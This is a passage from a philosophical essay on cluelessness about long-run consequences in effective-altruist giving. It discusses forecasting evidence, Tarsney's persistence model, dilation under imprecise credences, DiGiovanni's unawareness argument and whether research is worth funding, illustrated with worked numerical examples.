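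The careful evidence on forecasting accuracy extends to about twenty-five years ahead. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by the large grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found it hard to learn from older forecasts, partly because many were stated too vaguely to score. Open Philanthropy had commissioned a study to fill the gap, but the results were also hard to interpret. Tarsney knows of no data set of forecasts that looked more than a century ahead.

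The largest recent exercise covers a much shorter period. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast dangers to humanity. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall. Both underestimated progress in AI. According to the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts gave probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the results that language models achieved on three standard tests, while the superforecasters gave 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%.

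These figures show how quickly feedback can produce strong evidence. If the three questions were independent, the results would favour the experts' model of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 17 to 1. The questions probably weren't independent, because all three concerned the same kind of system. The experts' advantage also did not carry over to the tournament as a whole. But even a much smaller ratio could settle which of two forecasting methods to trust.

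There may be an indirect way to get some feedback on forecasts about the far future. DiGiovanni suggests testing forecasting methods in fields where new considerations have overturned people's views at different rates, to see which methods hold up as the rate rises. A method that did well even in the fields with the highest rates would deserve more trust elsewhere. It is hard to say how much more, because the far future may be less familiar than any field in the test.

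### Forecasting only what lasts

Defenders of longtermism have a reply that depends little on forecasting. In their view, a donor needs to find a state of the world that is better than its alternative and that will last once it is in place, but she doesn't need to know what will happen in the year 12,000.

The mathematics of prediction gives this some support. In systems that gradually lose every trace of their starting point, the advantage of even the best forecast over the long-run average shrinks to zero as the horizon grows. *On the Limits of Prediction* (2026) emphasises that the speed and pattern of this decline differ between systems. Suppose a country is either a democracy or a dictatorship, with a 1% chance each year of switching from one to the other. Someone who knows its present government can predict which it will be, with at least 80% reliability, for the next 25 years. If the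 yearly chance is 0.01%, she can do so for about 2,550 years, even though she can't predict elections or wars over that period.

Tarsney models this idea by comparing two grants of $1 million. One pays for public health in poor countries and produces the equivalent of 10,000 years of healthy life. The other pays for work to prevent human extinction, such as pandemic research. The second grant's benefit lasts until a later event cancels it, either because a different catastrophe destroys civilisation anyway or because another civilisation would have arisen in its place. Tarsney represents all the uncertainty about particular events in the far future with one number, *r*, the yearly rate of these cancelling events.

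If humanity stays on Earth with its present level of wellbeing, the value of the extinction grant is roughly its effect on the probability of survival times the value of each year of civilisation, divided by *r*. Tarsney assumes very cautiously that $1 million raises the probability of survival by 2 in 100 trillion. The grant then beats the health grant only if *r* is below about 1.2 in 100 million per year, which he considers extremely demanding. If people eventually settle other stars, the threshold rises to about 1.35 in 10,000 because the value at stake grows with time. Under the less cautious assumptions that the grant raises the probability of survival by 1 in 10 billion and that a civilisation in the solar system is worth a hundred times as much per year as today's, the threshold is 6 in 1,000 even if people never settle other stars.

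Tarsney thinks *r* is below 1 in 100 per year, but he sees no clear reason to rule out a value as small as 10⁻²⁰. In the model with space settlement, the extinction grant is worth about a millionth of the health grant if *r* is 1 in 100, and about 450 billion times as much if *r* is 1 in 100 million. On these figures, a donor with imprecise credences about *r* alone would find the two grants incomparable. The extinction grant would still beat doing nothing on every one of the donor's credence functions, because *r* changes the size of the benefit but cannot make it a harm.

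A clueless donor's trouble starts with Tarsney's assumptions, which are that the probabilities are precise, that the target state is better than its alternative, and that the grant makes it more likely. Suppose the donor's evidence also allows that the grant could *reduce* the probability of survival by 2 in 100 trillion, perhaps because pandemic research might cause an outbreak. In the Earth-bound model with *r* at 1 in 100 million, the grant is then worth anywhere between −1.19 and +1.19 times the health grant. If *r* is a hundred times lower, the range widens to between −5.85 and +5.85. Greater persistence increases both the possible benefit and the possible harm, but it doesn't help the donor determine which to expect.

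DiGiovanni argues for both of these points. He thinks that people have too coarse an idea of the possible lasting states to rank them reliably. He also thinks that they are unaware of much that determines whether an intervention leads toward a given state or away from it. Max Daniel was more hopeful in Stafforini's thread. In 2019 he thought that avoiding extinction had positive expected value, though he did not find this obvious, and in 2023 he said that he still basically believed it. But he claimed only that *some* actions of this kind are robustly good, since an attempt to reduce the risk of extinction can increase it.

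The persistent-states reply therefore makes the research problem much smaller without solving it. Investigators can study whether a particular policy makes a pandemic more or less likely this century, where they can hope for some feedback, rather than forecast ten thousand years of history. They still have to ask whether the survival of civilisation is good on balance, and how confident anyone can be in the answer.

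### When cluelessness is passed on

The programme that acts through population illustrates the difference. Suppose the donor's probability that a larger population is good runs from 0.4 to 0.6. Even after a perfect study of how the programme affects population, she will not know whether to fund it, because the plan of funding it if it raises population is worth between −10 and +10 units. Her cluelessness has moved from the programme's effect on population to whether a larger population is good, as the critic predicted.

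Suppose that other work has moved her range for the value of a larger population to between 0.55 and 0.75. The plan is then worth between +5 and +25, and the perfect study settles what she should do. The same study was useless until there was enough evidence about the value of a larger population to put her whole range on one side of 0.5.

So a donor who wants research to reduce her cluelessness should trace the route from the finding to the total value of her act and find the links where her range still includes both answers. Even good studies may be a waste of money if they only make the other links more precise. If astronomers find an asteroid heading for Earth, they can establish beyond reasonable doubt that deflecting it would save humanity, which is far stronger evidence than anyone has about the long-run effects of bednets. But further surveys can't show them whether humanity's survival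 makes the far future better.

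## When learning leaves the agent less settled

When a study fails to settle a choice, a donor with imprecise credences may not be able to simply go back to what she was going to do anyway. She can start with a clear reason to fund a programme and lose that reason after receiving an accurate finding, and this can happen whatever the finding is.

### Dilation

*The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) introduces the problem with two flips of a coin. Each flip has a probability of exactly one half of landing heads, but the agent has no idea how the flips are connected. The second may always match the first, always differ from it, or do anything in between.

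Let *x* be the probability that both flips land heads, which can be anything from 0 to 0.5. Before she sees anything, her probability that the second flip lands heads is one half on every function in her set. If the first flip lands heads, that probability becomes *x*/0.5, or 2*x*, which ranges from 0 to 1. If the first flip lands tails, it becomes 1 − 2*x*, which has the same range. Either way, seeing the first flip takes her from a precise probability to total ignorance about the second. This is dilation, in which an agent's range of probabilities for a claim widens whatever the evidence turns out to be.

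The programme that acts through population has the same structure. Suppose it does 10 units of visible good and is equally likely to raise or lower the population, and its long-run effect is either +100 or −100. The donor's probability that a larger population is good, *q*, ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 across her probability functions, and she sees no connection between whether it is good and whether the programme will produce it. Her probability that the long-run effect is good is then 0.5*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*), which is one half whatever *q* is. The long-run effects cancel on every function, as they did for the old lady crossing the road, so she should fund the programme for its visible benefit. Then someone offers her a free, perfectly accurate study of how the programme affects population.

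| What she knows | Probability that the long-run effect is good | Value of funding |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.5 | +10 |
| It raises population | 0.2 to 0.8 | −50 to +70 |
| It lowers population | 0.2 to 0.8 | −50 to +70 |

The study turns her simple cluelessness into complex cluelessness. She has learned something true and relevant, and funding the programme is now incomparable with doing nothing.

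Nobody can avoid this by choosing the set of probability functions more carefully. Wasserman and Seidenfeld note that anyone who insists on immunity to dilation, and accepts that fair coins exist, has to give up imprecise probabilities altogether. Any claim with a range of probabilities can be paired with the toss of an unrelated fair coin. The statement that either the claim is true and the coin landed heads, or the claim is false and the coin landed tails, then has a probability of exactly one half until somebody looks at the coin.

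### Paying to avoid free evidence

How much dilation harms the donor depends on her decision rule. Suppose she picks the option whose lowest expected value across her set is highest, a rule decision theorists call Γ-maximin. Before the study, she funds the programme, because it is worth 10 on every function. After the study, funding has a worst case of −50 whatever the study finds, so she does nothing and gets 0. She can foresee this. If she expects to follow the rule at each step, she should be willing to give up as much as 10 units to avoid seeing the results.

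Good's theorem rules out such behaviour for an agent with precise credences. London and Mohseni's *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) credits Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld with showing in 2008 that this guarantee can fail when credences are imprecise.

Maximality is more lenient and permits both options after the study. The donor may still fund the programme and lose nothing, but she may also walk away, which is 10 units worse on every function than funding the programme without the study. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele prefer rules that merely permit an agent to turn down free evidence over rules that require her to.

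In *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, Iskandar (2026) proves that, under Γ-maximin, free information never has negative value if the agent can choose a plan that ignores it, but can have negative value if she can't. In Iskandar's counterexample, a bet pays +1 if a visible signal matches a hidden fact and −1 if it doesn't, and not betting pays 0. The agent's set includes one probability function on which the signal and the fact always match and another on which they always differ. Her worst case is −½ if she has to bet after one value of the signal and abstain after the other, but 0 if she can abstain after both.

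Iskandar also warns against estimating a study's worth by calculating the ordinary value of information on each probability function and reporting the range. She shows that the value to someone who follows Γ-maximin can lie above that whole range. Suppose one act yields +1 in one state and −1 in the other, a second act yields the reverse, and the agent is totally ignorant about the state. On any single function, perfect information is worth between 0 and 1. But the agent can guarantee only −1 now and could guarantee +1 if she knew the state, so the information is worth 2 to her. The gap disappears if she can choose an act by tossing a fair coin, which guarantees an expected value of 0. Maximality doesn't yield a single figure without some further convention.

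Iskandar applies the method to a standard model of chemotherapy side effects, which compares ordinary care with a more expensive treatment meant to keep patients out of hospital. With the usual single set of probabilities, perfect information is worth about £329 per patient. Iskandar then allows three readings of the evidence on the treatment, two sources for the baseline risk and two for mortality in hospital, along with every mixture of the resulting models. The value then ranges from £84 to £514, and which treatment is better depends on the reading. Perfect information at £50 per patient would still be worth buying under every one of these models and mixtures. So someone who cannot rank two options can still know that information about them is worth its price. But doctors can find out what happens to their patients, and a clueless donor could hardly claim ranges this narrow for the far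 future.

### Whether the study did any harm

One reply is that dilation reveals ignorance that was already there. The donor never knew whether a larger population is good. Her probability of one half looked precise only because her ignorance applied equally to both possible outcomes of the programme, and the study removed that symmetry.

The philosopher Roger White, a critic of imprecise credences, devised a puzzle that tests this reply. Someone who knows whether a claim is true paints the claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. An onlooker who has no idea whether the claim is true sees the coin land with the claim facing up, so it landed heads if and only if the claim is true. White thinks the onlooker's probability for heads should stay at one half. But Lingamneni (2014), in *A frequentist analysis of White's Coin Puzzle*,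 argues that the puzzle supports suspending judgment if probabilities are about frequencies. Imagining many tosses makes this plausible. If the claim is true, every toss that lands with it facing up is heads, and if it is false, none of them is, so no long series of such tosses comes out half heads.

This explains why the range widens, but a follower of Γ-maximin still loses 10 units. She can avoid the loss by choosing a whole plan before she sees the study. Funding the programme whatever the study finds is worth +10 on every function. Funding it only if the study finds that it raises population is worth between −25 and +35, and so is funding it only if the study finds that it lowers population. Γ-maximin therefore picks funding regardless, which makes the study worth 0 instead of −10, in line with Iskandar's theorem. But once she has read the results, the same rule requires her to abandon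 the plan, so she might have to sign the funding contract before she opens the report. Under maximality she doesn't need to commit in advance, because funding the programme remains permissible after she reads the results.

More evidence would also help. Stewart and Nielsen, in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, observe that Bayesians often appeal to the long run, in which differences between starting probabilities wash out, whereas dilation happens in the short run. Suppose later work moved the donor's range for *q* to between 0.6 and 0.75. She would then fund the programme only if it raises population, and this plan is worth between 15 and 30 units, compared with 10 for funding it regardless. Her difficulty arose because she had answered only one of two linked questions, and it will be permanent if nobody can ever answer the other.

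### The argument from unawareness

Dilation can trouble someone who has a complete list of the open questions. Donors don't have one, and DiGiovanni thinks this undermines every comparison they make on impartial grounds. DiGiovanni's 2026 summary divides the argument into three premises:

1. The normative premise is that an impartial altruist may prefer A to B only if she has reason to expect that an idealised version of herself, able to weigh up all the consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
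2. The conceptual premise is that if her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no basis for expecting A's value to be higher than B's, lower, or equal. The two acts are then incomparable.
3. The empirical premise is that, because of unawareness, everyone's understanding of any two acts really is that coarse.

So nobody is justified in preferring one act to another on these grounds. Honesty, compassion and loyalty can still guide people, because they don't depend on adding up consequences across all time.

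DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, makes the comparison more exact. An agent lists the hypotheses she has thought of and adds a "catch-all" covering every possible world they leave out. She considers various ways of filling in the detail of each hypothesis and has a set of probability functions over the results. She then compares acts by a rule like maximality. Splitting the hypotheses more finely doesn't solve the problem, because each new category needs its own catch-all.

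Many of the objections reject only one premise. Someone could say that an agent should ignore consequences she is clueless about when comparing options. DiGiovanni replies that the way she divides effects into those she can weigh and those she can't seems arbitrary. If her approach worked, he thinks, it would arguably favour helping people in the near term. Others defend precise credences. Greaves and MacAskill think unawareness threatens precise expected values no more than ordinary uncertainty does, and they doubt that any plausible degree of imprecision would defeat the case for longtermism. DiGiovanni answers that under ordinary uncertainty an agent can at least say which outcomes she is trading off.

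### Why a discovery stops unknown effects from cancelling

DiGiovanni bases the empirical premise partly on effective altruists' record of reversing their conclusions and of discovering new scales on which their acts might matter. For example, someone donating to provide bednets might start by counting the lives saved. She then realises that the survivors will eat meat, which is bad for farmed animals, and later that farming takes land from wild animals, whose lives may contain more suffering than pleasure. Each realisation can reverse her previous conclusion.

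She might answer that the considerations she hasn't thought of are as likely to favour the programme as to count against it, so they cancel out. DiGiovanni replies that discovering a new consideration should also change what she believes about those she has yet to discover.

Suppose ten considerations remain undiscovered, each either good or bad for the programme. On one view, exactly five are bad. On another, every number of bad ones from zero to ten is equally likely. Both views give a probability of one half that the next discovery will be bad. If it is bad, the probability that the following one is also bad falls to 0.44 on the first view, because four of the remaining nine are bad, and rises to 0.67 on the second, because one bad consideration is evidence of more. If it is good, the two probabilities are 0.56 and 0.33. A donor who can't choose between these views starts with a precise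 probability of one half, but either discovery spreads it into a range, which is another case of dilation.

Her probability would stay at one half if each consideration were like a separate toss of a fair coin. So the claim that unknown effects cancel is much less modest than it sounds, because it assumes that discoveries carry no information about what is left to discover.

Robi Rahman, commenting on DiGiovanni's summary, called this great news, because if a discovery shows which way earlier estimates were biased, people should correct them and act. DiGiovanni replied that the evidence points in several directions and that it is unclear how to combine it. People who like to act may think first of reasons for acting, and cautious people of ways things could go wrong. Their interests and the people they talk to also affect what they think of. Rahman's advice works for an agent with precise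 credences. If she gave the two views of the ten considerations equal weight, her credence would move to about 0.56 after a bad discovery and she would carry on. As with dilation, the main question is whether anything justifies the weights.

### Information and the unaware agent

The economist Spyros Galanis showed in 2015 that information can leave an unaware agent worse off. Suppose, for example, that a donor's nets do 10 units of good if they all go inland, but 10 units of harm if they all go to villages by a lake, where people use them for fishing and wipe out the fish. A donor who has never thought of fishing splits the nets equally and gets 0. If she then learns from an accurate survey that villagers by the lake make much more use of their nets, she sends everything there and gets −10. A donor who knew about the fishing would have gained 10 from the same survey by sending all the nets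 inland.

Unlike the donor who faces dilation, she has no reason to avoid the survey. It looks well worth having by her current probabilities, and Good's theorem supports taking it because the theorem uses those same probabilities to calculate the value of evidence.

Becoming aware of new possibilities can also help, and London and Mohseni prove a result of this kind about learning one's own values. In their example, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange until they realise that one mainly wants the seeds and the other the rind. They had treated "divide the orange" as a single option, but there are several ways to divide it, including one that suits them both.

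In the proof, an agent takes her best current act and distinguishes two ways of carrying it out. The proof assumes that her present valuation of the act equals the value she expects to assign it after looking more closely, and that she thinks the two versions might differ in value. Looking closely is then worth something in expectation, if it uses up nothing she values. For example, an act worth 10 might turn out to have two equally likely versions, one worth 4 and the other 16. Once she distinguishes them, she can choose the one worth 16 instead of settling for an expected value of 10.

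London and Mohseni add that this can resolve a conflict between values without anyone weighing them, if a new version is better by every value at stake. A clueless donor could look for a similar option. Suppose she finds a version of the population programme that includes family planning, does 8 units of visible good and leaves population unchanged. If population was the only long-run effect in question, this version beats doing nothing on every function, and she no longer needs to know whether a larger population is good.

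But the theorem assumes that the agent can tell which version is better once she has distinguished them. If the difference between 4 and 16 lies in effects a thousand years away, she may discover both versions and still have to choose blindly, which is worth 10 on average, as before. The assumption about her present valuation is also demanding, because it requires her to have an expectation about distinctions she hasn't yet drawn. DiGiovanni denies that anyone has a precise expectation of this kind about total consequences.

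### A gap or a permanent limit

Whether inquiry can remove unawareness depends on what kind of limitation it is. No finite mind will list every possibility in full detail, so the catch-all will never be empty. A critic can use this to pose a dilemma for DiGiovanni's argument. If unawareness is permanent, no human could ever predict the idealised comparison in the normative premise, so it seems wrong to require it. A donor who has considered everything she can could pick an act by tossing a coin and still be acting for the good of others. If unawareness is only a gap in present knowledge, people might eventually escape the predicament DiGiovanni describes.

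DiGiovanni's statements favour the second reading. He says that his empirical premise is largely about contingent facts. When a commenter asked in July 2026 whether humans would always be clueless, he answered that they are probably clueless now about how any two acts compare, but might be able to compare some acts if they had far more evidence and better models of the cosmos, which he thought would be very hard to achieve. This reading makes his argument less general, but it remains a serious challenge to anyone choosing today.

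A choice can be settled even if the catch-all isn't empty. Someone buying a present for a friend hasn't thought of everything, but nothing she has overlooked is likely to matter enough to change her choice. Suppose act A is better than act B by 10 units on the possibilities a donor has thought of, that the catch-all has a probability of 2%, and that within it A could be anything from 1,000 units worse than B to 1,000 units better. A's expected advantage then lies between −10.2 and +29.8. If research cut the probability of the catch-all to 0.9%, the range would be +0.9 to +18.9, and the donor could choose A.

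But research can also change the stakes. If the same work also showed that her acts might matter ten times as much as she had thought, the range would be about −80 to +100. She would then be further from a decision than when she began, even though she had fewer possibilities left to discover.

On the other side of the dilemma, the donor may not be to blame for tossing a coin, but she is still clueless, because she has no reason to think that the act she ends up with has the better consequences. She is also excused only if she has already looked for whatever guidance she could reasonably find, so even a donor who expects to remain clueless has to do some investigating before she tosses the coin.

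## Investigation as an act with unknown effects of its own

When a donor looks for guidance, she changes the world before she uses anything she finds. The money she spends on a study would otherwise have gone somewhere else. The people she hires leave other work, and other donors may copy her. These are off-target effects, meaning the effects an inquiry has other than through the better choices it makes possible. Someone who can't weigh the long-run effects of giving out bednets may be no better at weighing those of an institute that studies bednets.

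This problem remains even when a finding would settle the donor's choice about her programme.

### Loud and quiet ways of building capacity

DiGiovanni argued this point further in 2025 when discussing capacity-building, which covers anything that puts later altruists in a better position to do good. He divides capacity-building strategies by how much they disturb everything else. High-footprint strategies include building a movement, spreading values, gaining influence over governments, and trying to make civilisation wiser. Low-footprint strategies include saving money, getting to know a few influential people with very similar priorities, and doing research but sharing it selectively.

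The argument for high-footprint strategies is that the future will probably go better by a person's own values if people who share her goals have more power. DiGiovanni replies that "power" is a very coarse idea. It covers a group's influence over governments, how easily its ideas spread, its bargaining strength and its protection from catastrophe, and a movement that gains one may lose another. For example, a campaign that wins over ministers may provoke its opponents into organising.

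He adds an example in which an intervention is much more likely to help than to harm, yet its value is still unclear. It shifts 10 percentage points of probability from a bad lasting state of the world to a good one, and 1 percentage point from the bad state to an even worse one. Suppose the good state is better than the bad one by between 50 and 500 units, and the worst state is worse than the bad one by between 100 and 10,000. The intervention's value then ranges from (0.1 × 50) − (0.01 × 10,000) = −95 to (0.1 × 500) − (0.01 × 100) = +49.

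Quiet research and saving look much safer, and DiGiovanni grants that they might lead to better interventions later. He gives two examples of how they could still backfire. In one, someone puts money in escrow to wait for a promising opportunity, instead of spending it on herself. Others follow her example and save money they would otherwise have spent on something urgent that might have done a great deal of good. In the other, someone spends part of her free time asking whether any intervention could withstand future discoveries, instead of reflecting on virtue ethics. This changes which plans come to mind later, and she attempts something worse than she otherwise would have.

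He expects readers to find these examples fussy. He thinks they seem so because people give an act's intended effects a special status and picture their future selves as perfectly coherent extensions of their present ones.

The research-first reply can't rely on research that is kept entirely private, because Greaves and MacAskill's argument for the meta-option requires later philanthropists to take note of the results. A researcher can limit the side effects by telling fewer people, but this helps only if it reduces the side effects by more than it reduces the benefit.

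### Whose standpoint counts

A natural defence of research is that the donor, or whoever succeeds her, will later know more and so choose better. In the earlier example, a donor who gets a favourable finding from a study that is right 90% of the time will think the programme worth between about 38 and 95 units. Funding it will then be the better choice under every function in her set, and she will have good reason to be glad she looked.

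DiGiovanni answers that research has to look good from the agent's present standpoint, not from a wiser successor's. The donor is deciding whether to put her successor in a position to make a well-informed choice, and she has to count everything else that doing so would bring about. The successor can approve only the choice about the programme, and she may know no more than the donor does now about who copied the study or what the researchers would otherwise have done with their time.

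In the escrow example, suppose that the urgent project the imitators gave up was worth somewhere between −60 and +60 units in expectation. Giving it up is then also worth between −60 and +60, so we can't conclude that nothing was lost, even though nobody could have justified paying for the project on impartial grounds. If nobody can assess an act, nobody can assess the effect of preventing it either, and someone who sets an example of saving has to take responsibility for that effect too.

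A donor who can't tell whether humanity's survival is good can still have grounds for thinking it good to make humanity's descendants wiser. Some critics deny this, but whether people will exist and whether they will be well informed are different questions. An employer who doubts that she should have hired someone can still want him to have accurate information, unless she thinks he is working against her. The critics are right about donors who fear that future people will have bad aims, since knowledge would make those people more dangerous.

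### What off-target effects do to a good study

Following the 90% study was worth 10 to 70 units more than doing nothing, so it was better on every function in the donor's set. That calculation left out off-target effects. Suppose their expected value ranges from −200 to +200 across her functions, and any view about the programme can be combined with any view about these effects. These figures are the difference between studying and doing nothing, because doing nothing also affects other people.

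| Expected off-target effects | Value of studying compared with doing nothing | What maximality permits |
|---|---|---|
| none | +10 to +70 | only studying |
| −5 to +5 | +5 to +75 | only studying |
| −11 to +200 | −1 to +270 | either |
| −200 to +200 | −190 to +270 | either |

Studying remains better than doing nothing only if its worst off-target effect is smaller than 10 units. With the widest range of off-target effects, studying is incomparable with both doing nothing and funding the programme at once, since its advantage over each ran from 10 to 70 units before those effects were counted. Adding the study therefore leaves the donor with three options she can't rank instead of two.

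A study is more valuable if its finding can inform more than one choice. If the same study settled more than twenty choices like this one, the gains would exceed 200 units even on the most pessimistic function. But the side effects would have to stay the same size as the finding informed more decisions, and the donor would need some idea of how many decisions there will be. When a critic argued that repeated exploration must eventually prove worthwhile, DiGiovanni replied that nobody knows how much time is left for that to happen.

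DiGiovanni accepts that some comparisons are possible even when off-target effects are large. If they ran from +100 to +500, for example, the donor should study. But he thinks that people understand the full consequences of any concrete capacity-building strategy too coarsely to rule out large effects in either direction, for much the same reasons that they can't weigh the remote effects of bednets. He thinks anyone defending a particular strategy has to show that it is an exception, and that the burden of proof is high.

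### Why a small sure gain does not help

As in the earlier donation example, a small certain benefit can't settle the choice. If the study also did 5 units of good by giving work to people who need it, its value would range from −185 to +275. The certain benefit would have to exceed 190 units to settle the choice.

The same point defeats the argument that a donor should bet on research because it might help at least a little and, if nobody can know its effects, she loses nothing by trying. This argument would work if the alternative to "research helps" were "research makes no difference in expectation". But DiGiovanni claims that the value of research is indeterminate, with serious expected harm on some reasonable probability functions, and a slight advantage on others can't outweigh that harm.

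Someone could object that this is a reason to doubt maximality rather than research. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, by a contributor writing as "unsharp", makes this objection. It was an entry in the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), an online event devoted to DiGiovanni's argument. In the table's third row, the study might do 270 units of good at best and 1 unit of harm at worst. Maximality treats this row exactly like the fourth, permitting us either to run the study or not. If evidence then moved the worst off-target effect from −11 to −9, maximality would *require* the study. It is odd that such a small change should alter the verdict when far stronger evidence did not.

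The essay suggests that one option can be better than another to a degree. In the simplest version, when an option's value relative to doing nothing ranges from negative to positive, the degree to which it is better is the midpoint of that range divided by half its width. The third row gets 0.99 and the fourth gets 40/230, or 0.17. The extra 5 units raise the fourth row's figure to 0.20, so a small sure gain now makes a difference. The essay recommends betting on the best-supported strategies in proportion to their support, and ranks research to improve people's estimates highest, along with building up money and talent.

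I find the complaint about maximality more convincing than the remedy.

The midpoint depends entirely on the endpoints. If the off-target effects ran from −300 to +200, the study would score −0.04 and the advice would reverse. DiGiovanni replied in the comments that he sees no reason to think the upper endpoint is further from zero than the lower one. The essay's author answered that the arguments for quiet capacity-building are stronger than those against it, and that past discoveries have reversed the case for specific large schemes more often than the case for learning and saving. That is some evidence, but people have examined the large schemes much more closely, and hardly anyone has tried to trace the effects of a decade of quiet reading.

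Another of the competition's judges pointed out that comparing midpoints can rank two options differently once the same background event is added to both. Suppose that on four probability functions act A is worth 1, −1, −1 and −1, while act B is worth 0, 0, 0 and −2. A's range has the higher midpoint. But if an unrelated event worth −1, −1, 1 and 1 on the same functions is added to both acts, B's range has the higher midpoint. The essay's author accepts this result and notes that other graded rules are possible. This is a serious drawback for a donor worried about off-target effects, because her choice could depend on distant events she can't influence.

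### Do the side effects of quiet study cancel?

The side effects of reading in a library for an evening seem similar in kind to those of helping the old lady across the road. If the reading is a case of simple cluelessness, its side effects cancel in expectation under every probability function, and the donor can rely on the range of +10 to +70.

This is correct about chance meetings, and it removes much of what might otherwise seem alarming. But DiGiovanni's examples differ. People who see a friend saving tend to save, and someone who spends months on a subject tends to form plans about it. These tendencies are systematic, and there are reasons to think their results good and reasons to think them bad.

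How much the unknown effects of a study matter depends on how likely they are. Suppose that all the random effects cancel, and that the only risk is that the study leads the donor to switch to a different scheme, worth between −60 and +60 units in expectation. On the most pessimistic function, the study is worth 10 if she keeps to her plan and −60 if she switches. It still beats doing nothing on every function if the chance of switching is below one in seven, and it also beats funding the programme at once if the chance is below one in thirteen. An evening's reading could plausibly meet that standard. A career in research on how to do the most good might not, since people often take it up to change their plans.

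So the reply works best for research that is small, private and narrowly aimed, and less well for the institutes and research programmes that Greaves and MacAskill have in mind. DiGiovanni wouldn't accept it even for small, private research. In a 2026 comment, he approvingly cited a paper that denies simple cluelessness exists, and said that on a cosmic scale every act's off-target effects dwarf its intended consequences.

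### Does the argument prove too much?

Learning is useful for nearly any goal, so someone who knew nothing about a stranger's aims could still guess that accurate information would help the stranger achieve them. Learning also has side effects in every field. A medical student who reads about a rare disease may start seeing it everywhere, yet nobody concludes that medical students are clueless about whether to study. It would be strange if investigating to escape cluelessness were no better supported than acting at random.

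*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, an August 2026 essay, makes a related comparison with radical scepticism. If people could hold only beliefs they could prove to a determined doubter, they would have almost none, and most people sensibly reject that demand. Perhaps they should also reject the demand for proof that research is worthwhile.

The argument can be answered in the medical student's case, because her goal is her patients' health and her reading has only small side effects on that. If those side effects ranged from −2 to +2 units, a gain of between 10 and 70 would still be a gain of at least 8. An impartial altruist would learn just as much from the same reading, but has to count its side effects on everyone who will ever live. DiGiovanni's 2026 summary draws the dividing line at the point where a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details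 of a coarse picture.

On scepticism, DiGiovanni agrees that people have to take some things for granted, but he denies that this entitles them to assume that one act has better total consequences than another. For example, a person can trust her eyes without trusting her hunches about the next ten thousand years.

DiGiovanni, however, has said that he is "pretty plausibly clueless" about how his acts affect even his own and his loved ones' welfare over their lifetimes. If he is, cluelessness extends to more ordinary goals than the example of the medical student implies. The *Defusing* essay makes this point with everyday safety precautions. If exotic possibilities prevent every function from agreeing that precautions reduce the risk of injury, maximality can't recommend taking precautions, and the essay counts that as a reason to reject the rule as a complete account of what people have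 reason to do.

DiGiovanni responds by separating two claims that critics tend to run together: that people should, all things considered, take precautions and find out about the things they care about, and that they should do so *because the total consequences across all time are better*. The first is hard to deny, the second much less so. Accepting only the first is consistent and removes much of the absurdity, but it gives up the research-first reply, which recommended research because of the good it would do.

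### Deferring to a better-informed self

People often defer to those who know more. A patient has a reason to choose surgery if her doctor has seen the scan and advises her to have it. By the same reasoning, the donor should defer to the self she would be after the research, and so should want that self to make the decision.

Once she knows what her better-informed self thinks of the programme, she can defer to that view. But the principle of deference doesn't settle whether she should do the research that would make her better informed. If the research had no side effects, the 90% study would already be the best option on every function, and she wouldn't need the principle to see that. If it has side effects that nobody can weigh, her later self will be an expert on the programme but not on the study's other effects.

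A sharper argument uses deference to one's better-informed self as an objection to incomparability itself. DiGiovanni credits it to Hare (2010) and to Tarsney and colleagues (2025). In Hare's example, a person can't rank two prizes, and adding a small bonus to either wouldn't change that. A fair coin determines which prize goes into which of two closed boxes, and someone then adds this bonus, the "sugar", to the left box. She should take the left box, because each box is equally likely to hold either prize and the left one also holds the sugar. Yet she knows that if she looked inside, she would no longer prefer it, whatever she saw. Deferring to her better-informed self would mean not preferring it now.

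The population programme has the same structure. Its 10 units of visible good correspond to the sugar, and the free study of its effect on population corresponds to looking inside the box. Two attractive ways of reasoning conflict, and the conflict disappears if every pair of options can be ranked. This gives critics a reason to reject incomparability, and with it the problem of off-target effects in its present form.

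DiGiovanni responds that a donor should defer to a version of herself who has the same evidence but can reason about it without human limits. She needn't defer to versions of herself who have *more* evidence, because they face different decisions and have different reasons. He says he isn't confident about this, and that his argument for cluelessness doesn't need any principle of deference. The distinction makes sense of taking the sugar, but it also weakens the case for research, which relied on the donor trusting the self with more evidence.

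Even if the donor rejected incomparability, she still wouldn't know what to do. Suppose she decides she must have precise credences and settles on one half for the programme. The 90% study is then worth 40 units plus the expected value of its off-target effects. She should go ahead if that value is above −40 and stop if it is below. The argument from deference implies that she should have a figure for that value, but it provides no way to find one.

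### Setting aside the effects nobody can weigh

Jesse Clifton suggested that a donor might set aside the effects she is clueless about and decide on the rest. Giving to the Against Malaria Foundation saves lives in the near term, which is a reason to give. She has no idea how its other effects compare with those of keeping the money, so they provide no reason either way. That leaves her with an overall reason to give. Kollin and colleagues (2025) developed this approach, known as bracketing. It assumes only that effects nobody can weigh shouldn't decide the matter, not that they add up to zero.

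Bracketing, if acceptable, seems to justify research, but only if the donor may sort effects by how they come about. She keeps the effects that work through her later choice about the programme, a gain of between 10 and 70 units, sets aside the off-target effects, and commissions the study. DiGiovanni's complaint about arbitrary divisions applies to this sorting. If the donor happened to have a clear view of the effects of other donors copying her, she could just as well keep those and drop the effects of her own later choice. The same study might then look harmful.

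Defenders of bracketing therefore need a more principled way to divide up effects, but the candidates are less favourable to research. One is to divide effects by time and place. The programme's ±100 units lie mostly in the far future, and so do the off-target effects, which could occur anywhere in it. The donor can't say whether the study makes that part of history better or worse, so she sets all of it aside, including the benefit she hoped for. If the money for the study would otherwise buy nets that do 5 units of good over the next few years, only those 5 units are left to compare, and she should buy the nets.

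By contrast, if research into how families use their nets would make this decade's deliveries better by 8 units, she should pay for it, because both the benefit and the cost fall within the period she can assess.

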